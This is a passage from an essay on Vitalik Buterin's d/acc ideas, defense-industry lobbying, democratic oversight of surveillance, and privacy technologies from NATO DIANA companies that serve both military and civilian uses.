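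Her employer's sales to armies don't make her argument wrong. It isn't aimed at d/acc, and Buterin would agree with much of it, since he supported Ukraine and has never claimed that cryptography can stop missiles. Her point about factories is harder for him to answer. If the side that can build the most machines wins, a small country may not be able to protect itself with good defensive technology and would need a large ally. It would then rely on a strong protector, which he hoped technology would help people avoid.

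Zimmerman hopes that "deterrence through technological superiority" will secure peace, which is the same bet on one power that Buterin questioned in 2023. She might answer that some country will be superior anyway, and that it should be a democracy.

The threat of invasion justifies an army, but not every purchase by a security agency. It is an overwhelming reason for Ukraine to buy interceptors, but a much weaker one for the United States to keep images from San Clemente indefinitely, because no invasion is expected there. A government can therefore use a real military threat to win support for surveillance that does little to counter it, and secrecy may make this hard for voters to recognize.

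Companies that sell defense technology to the government also influence it, alongside voters. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* examined nine AI companies that work with the Pentagon or own large stakes in companies that do. Their spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Donations from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose by about 60 percent between 2022 and 2024. A former Anduril employee became under secretary of the Army. The largest traditional contractors spend far more, so the newer companies do not dominate Congress. They still have an advantage over residents of a border town, few of whom can hire a lobbyist.

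Democratic control is a good answer to Buterin where auditors and courts can see what an agency does and citizens can act on their findings. It is a weaker answer for classified systems. A well-run democracy may also later elect a worse government, which would inherit the cameras and stored data.

### Military buyers for privacy technology

Armies also need secrecy, so they fund some of the same technology as privacy advocates. NATO DIANA's *2026 Cohort of Companies* sorts the accelerator's companies into ten categories. The companies include a maker of "next-gen surveillance" and others whose products would fit easily into all four fields of d/acc. The list describes each company in one line and does not state who can buy its products, so the last column below is a judgment about possible uses.

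| Company | What it offers armed forces | Possible civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| Belfort, Belgium | Encrypted computing for sensitive data | Medical research on private records |
| Beechat, United Kingdom | A tactical radio mesh with cryptographic identity | Messages during an internet shutdown |
| DeployX, United States | Small antennas for decentralized communications | Emergency communications |
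| Pan Galactic, United Kingdom | Decentralized communications for space and defense missions | Links between commercial satellites |
| Datambit, United Kingdom | Detection of AI-made fake media | Checking videos in a newsroom |
| Microbium, Slovenia | Automatic monitoring for microbes | Testing drinking water |
| ATOM H2, Spain | Off-grid and backup power | Electricity for a remote village |

Belfort's field, encrypted computing, is particularly close to Buterin's interests. It lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Buterin wrote that much of biotechnology depends on sharing information, and that many people will share theirs only if they are confident it will be used for only one purpose. With encrypted computing, a hospital could let researchers look for patterns in its records without showing them any patient's file. Two allied armies could use the same method to compare lists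 of suspects without revealing the lists to each other.

"Decentralized" can mean different things to an army and to a privacy advocate. In a mesh network, each device passes messages to its neighbors, so an enemy cannot silence everyone by destroying one transmitter. That protects soldiers in battle, and it would also help protesters whose government had shut down the internet. But an army will want to decide which devices may join so that it can exclude captured radios. The network then still has a central authority, even though it has no central transmitter. If a government ran a civilian network the same way, it could exclude individual critics.

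Civilians have often gained from military work on privacy. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory developed the method behind Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which website. They needed civilians to use it too, because if only the navy had used it, any connection from the network would have been recognizable as the navy's. Governments have also tried to keep such tools for themselves. Until 1996, the United States controlled exports of strong encryption under the same rules as weapons.

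DIANA looks for companies with both military and civilian markets, so many of these tools will probably remain on sale to civilians. But military contracts may push some founders toward features and secrecy that only armies want. A company like Belfort has good reason to sell encrypted computing to hospitals and banks as well as armies, since civilian use would not weaken a military customer's protection. An army has less reason to want strangers on its radio mesh and may ask Beechat for a version that nobody else can buy or join.
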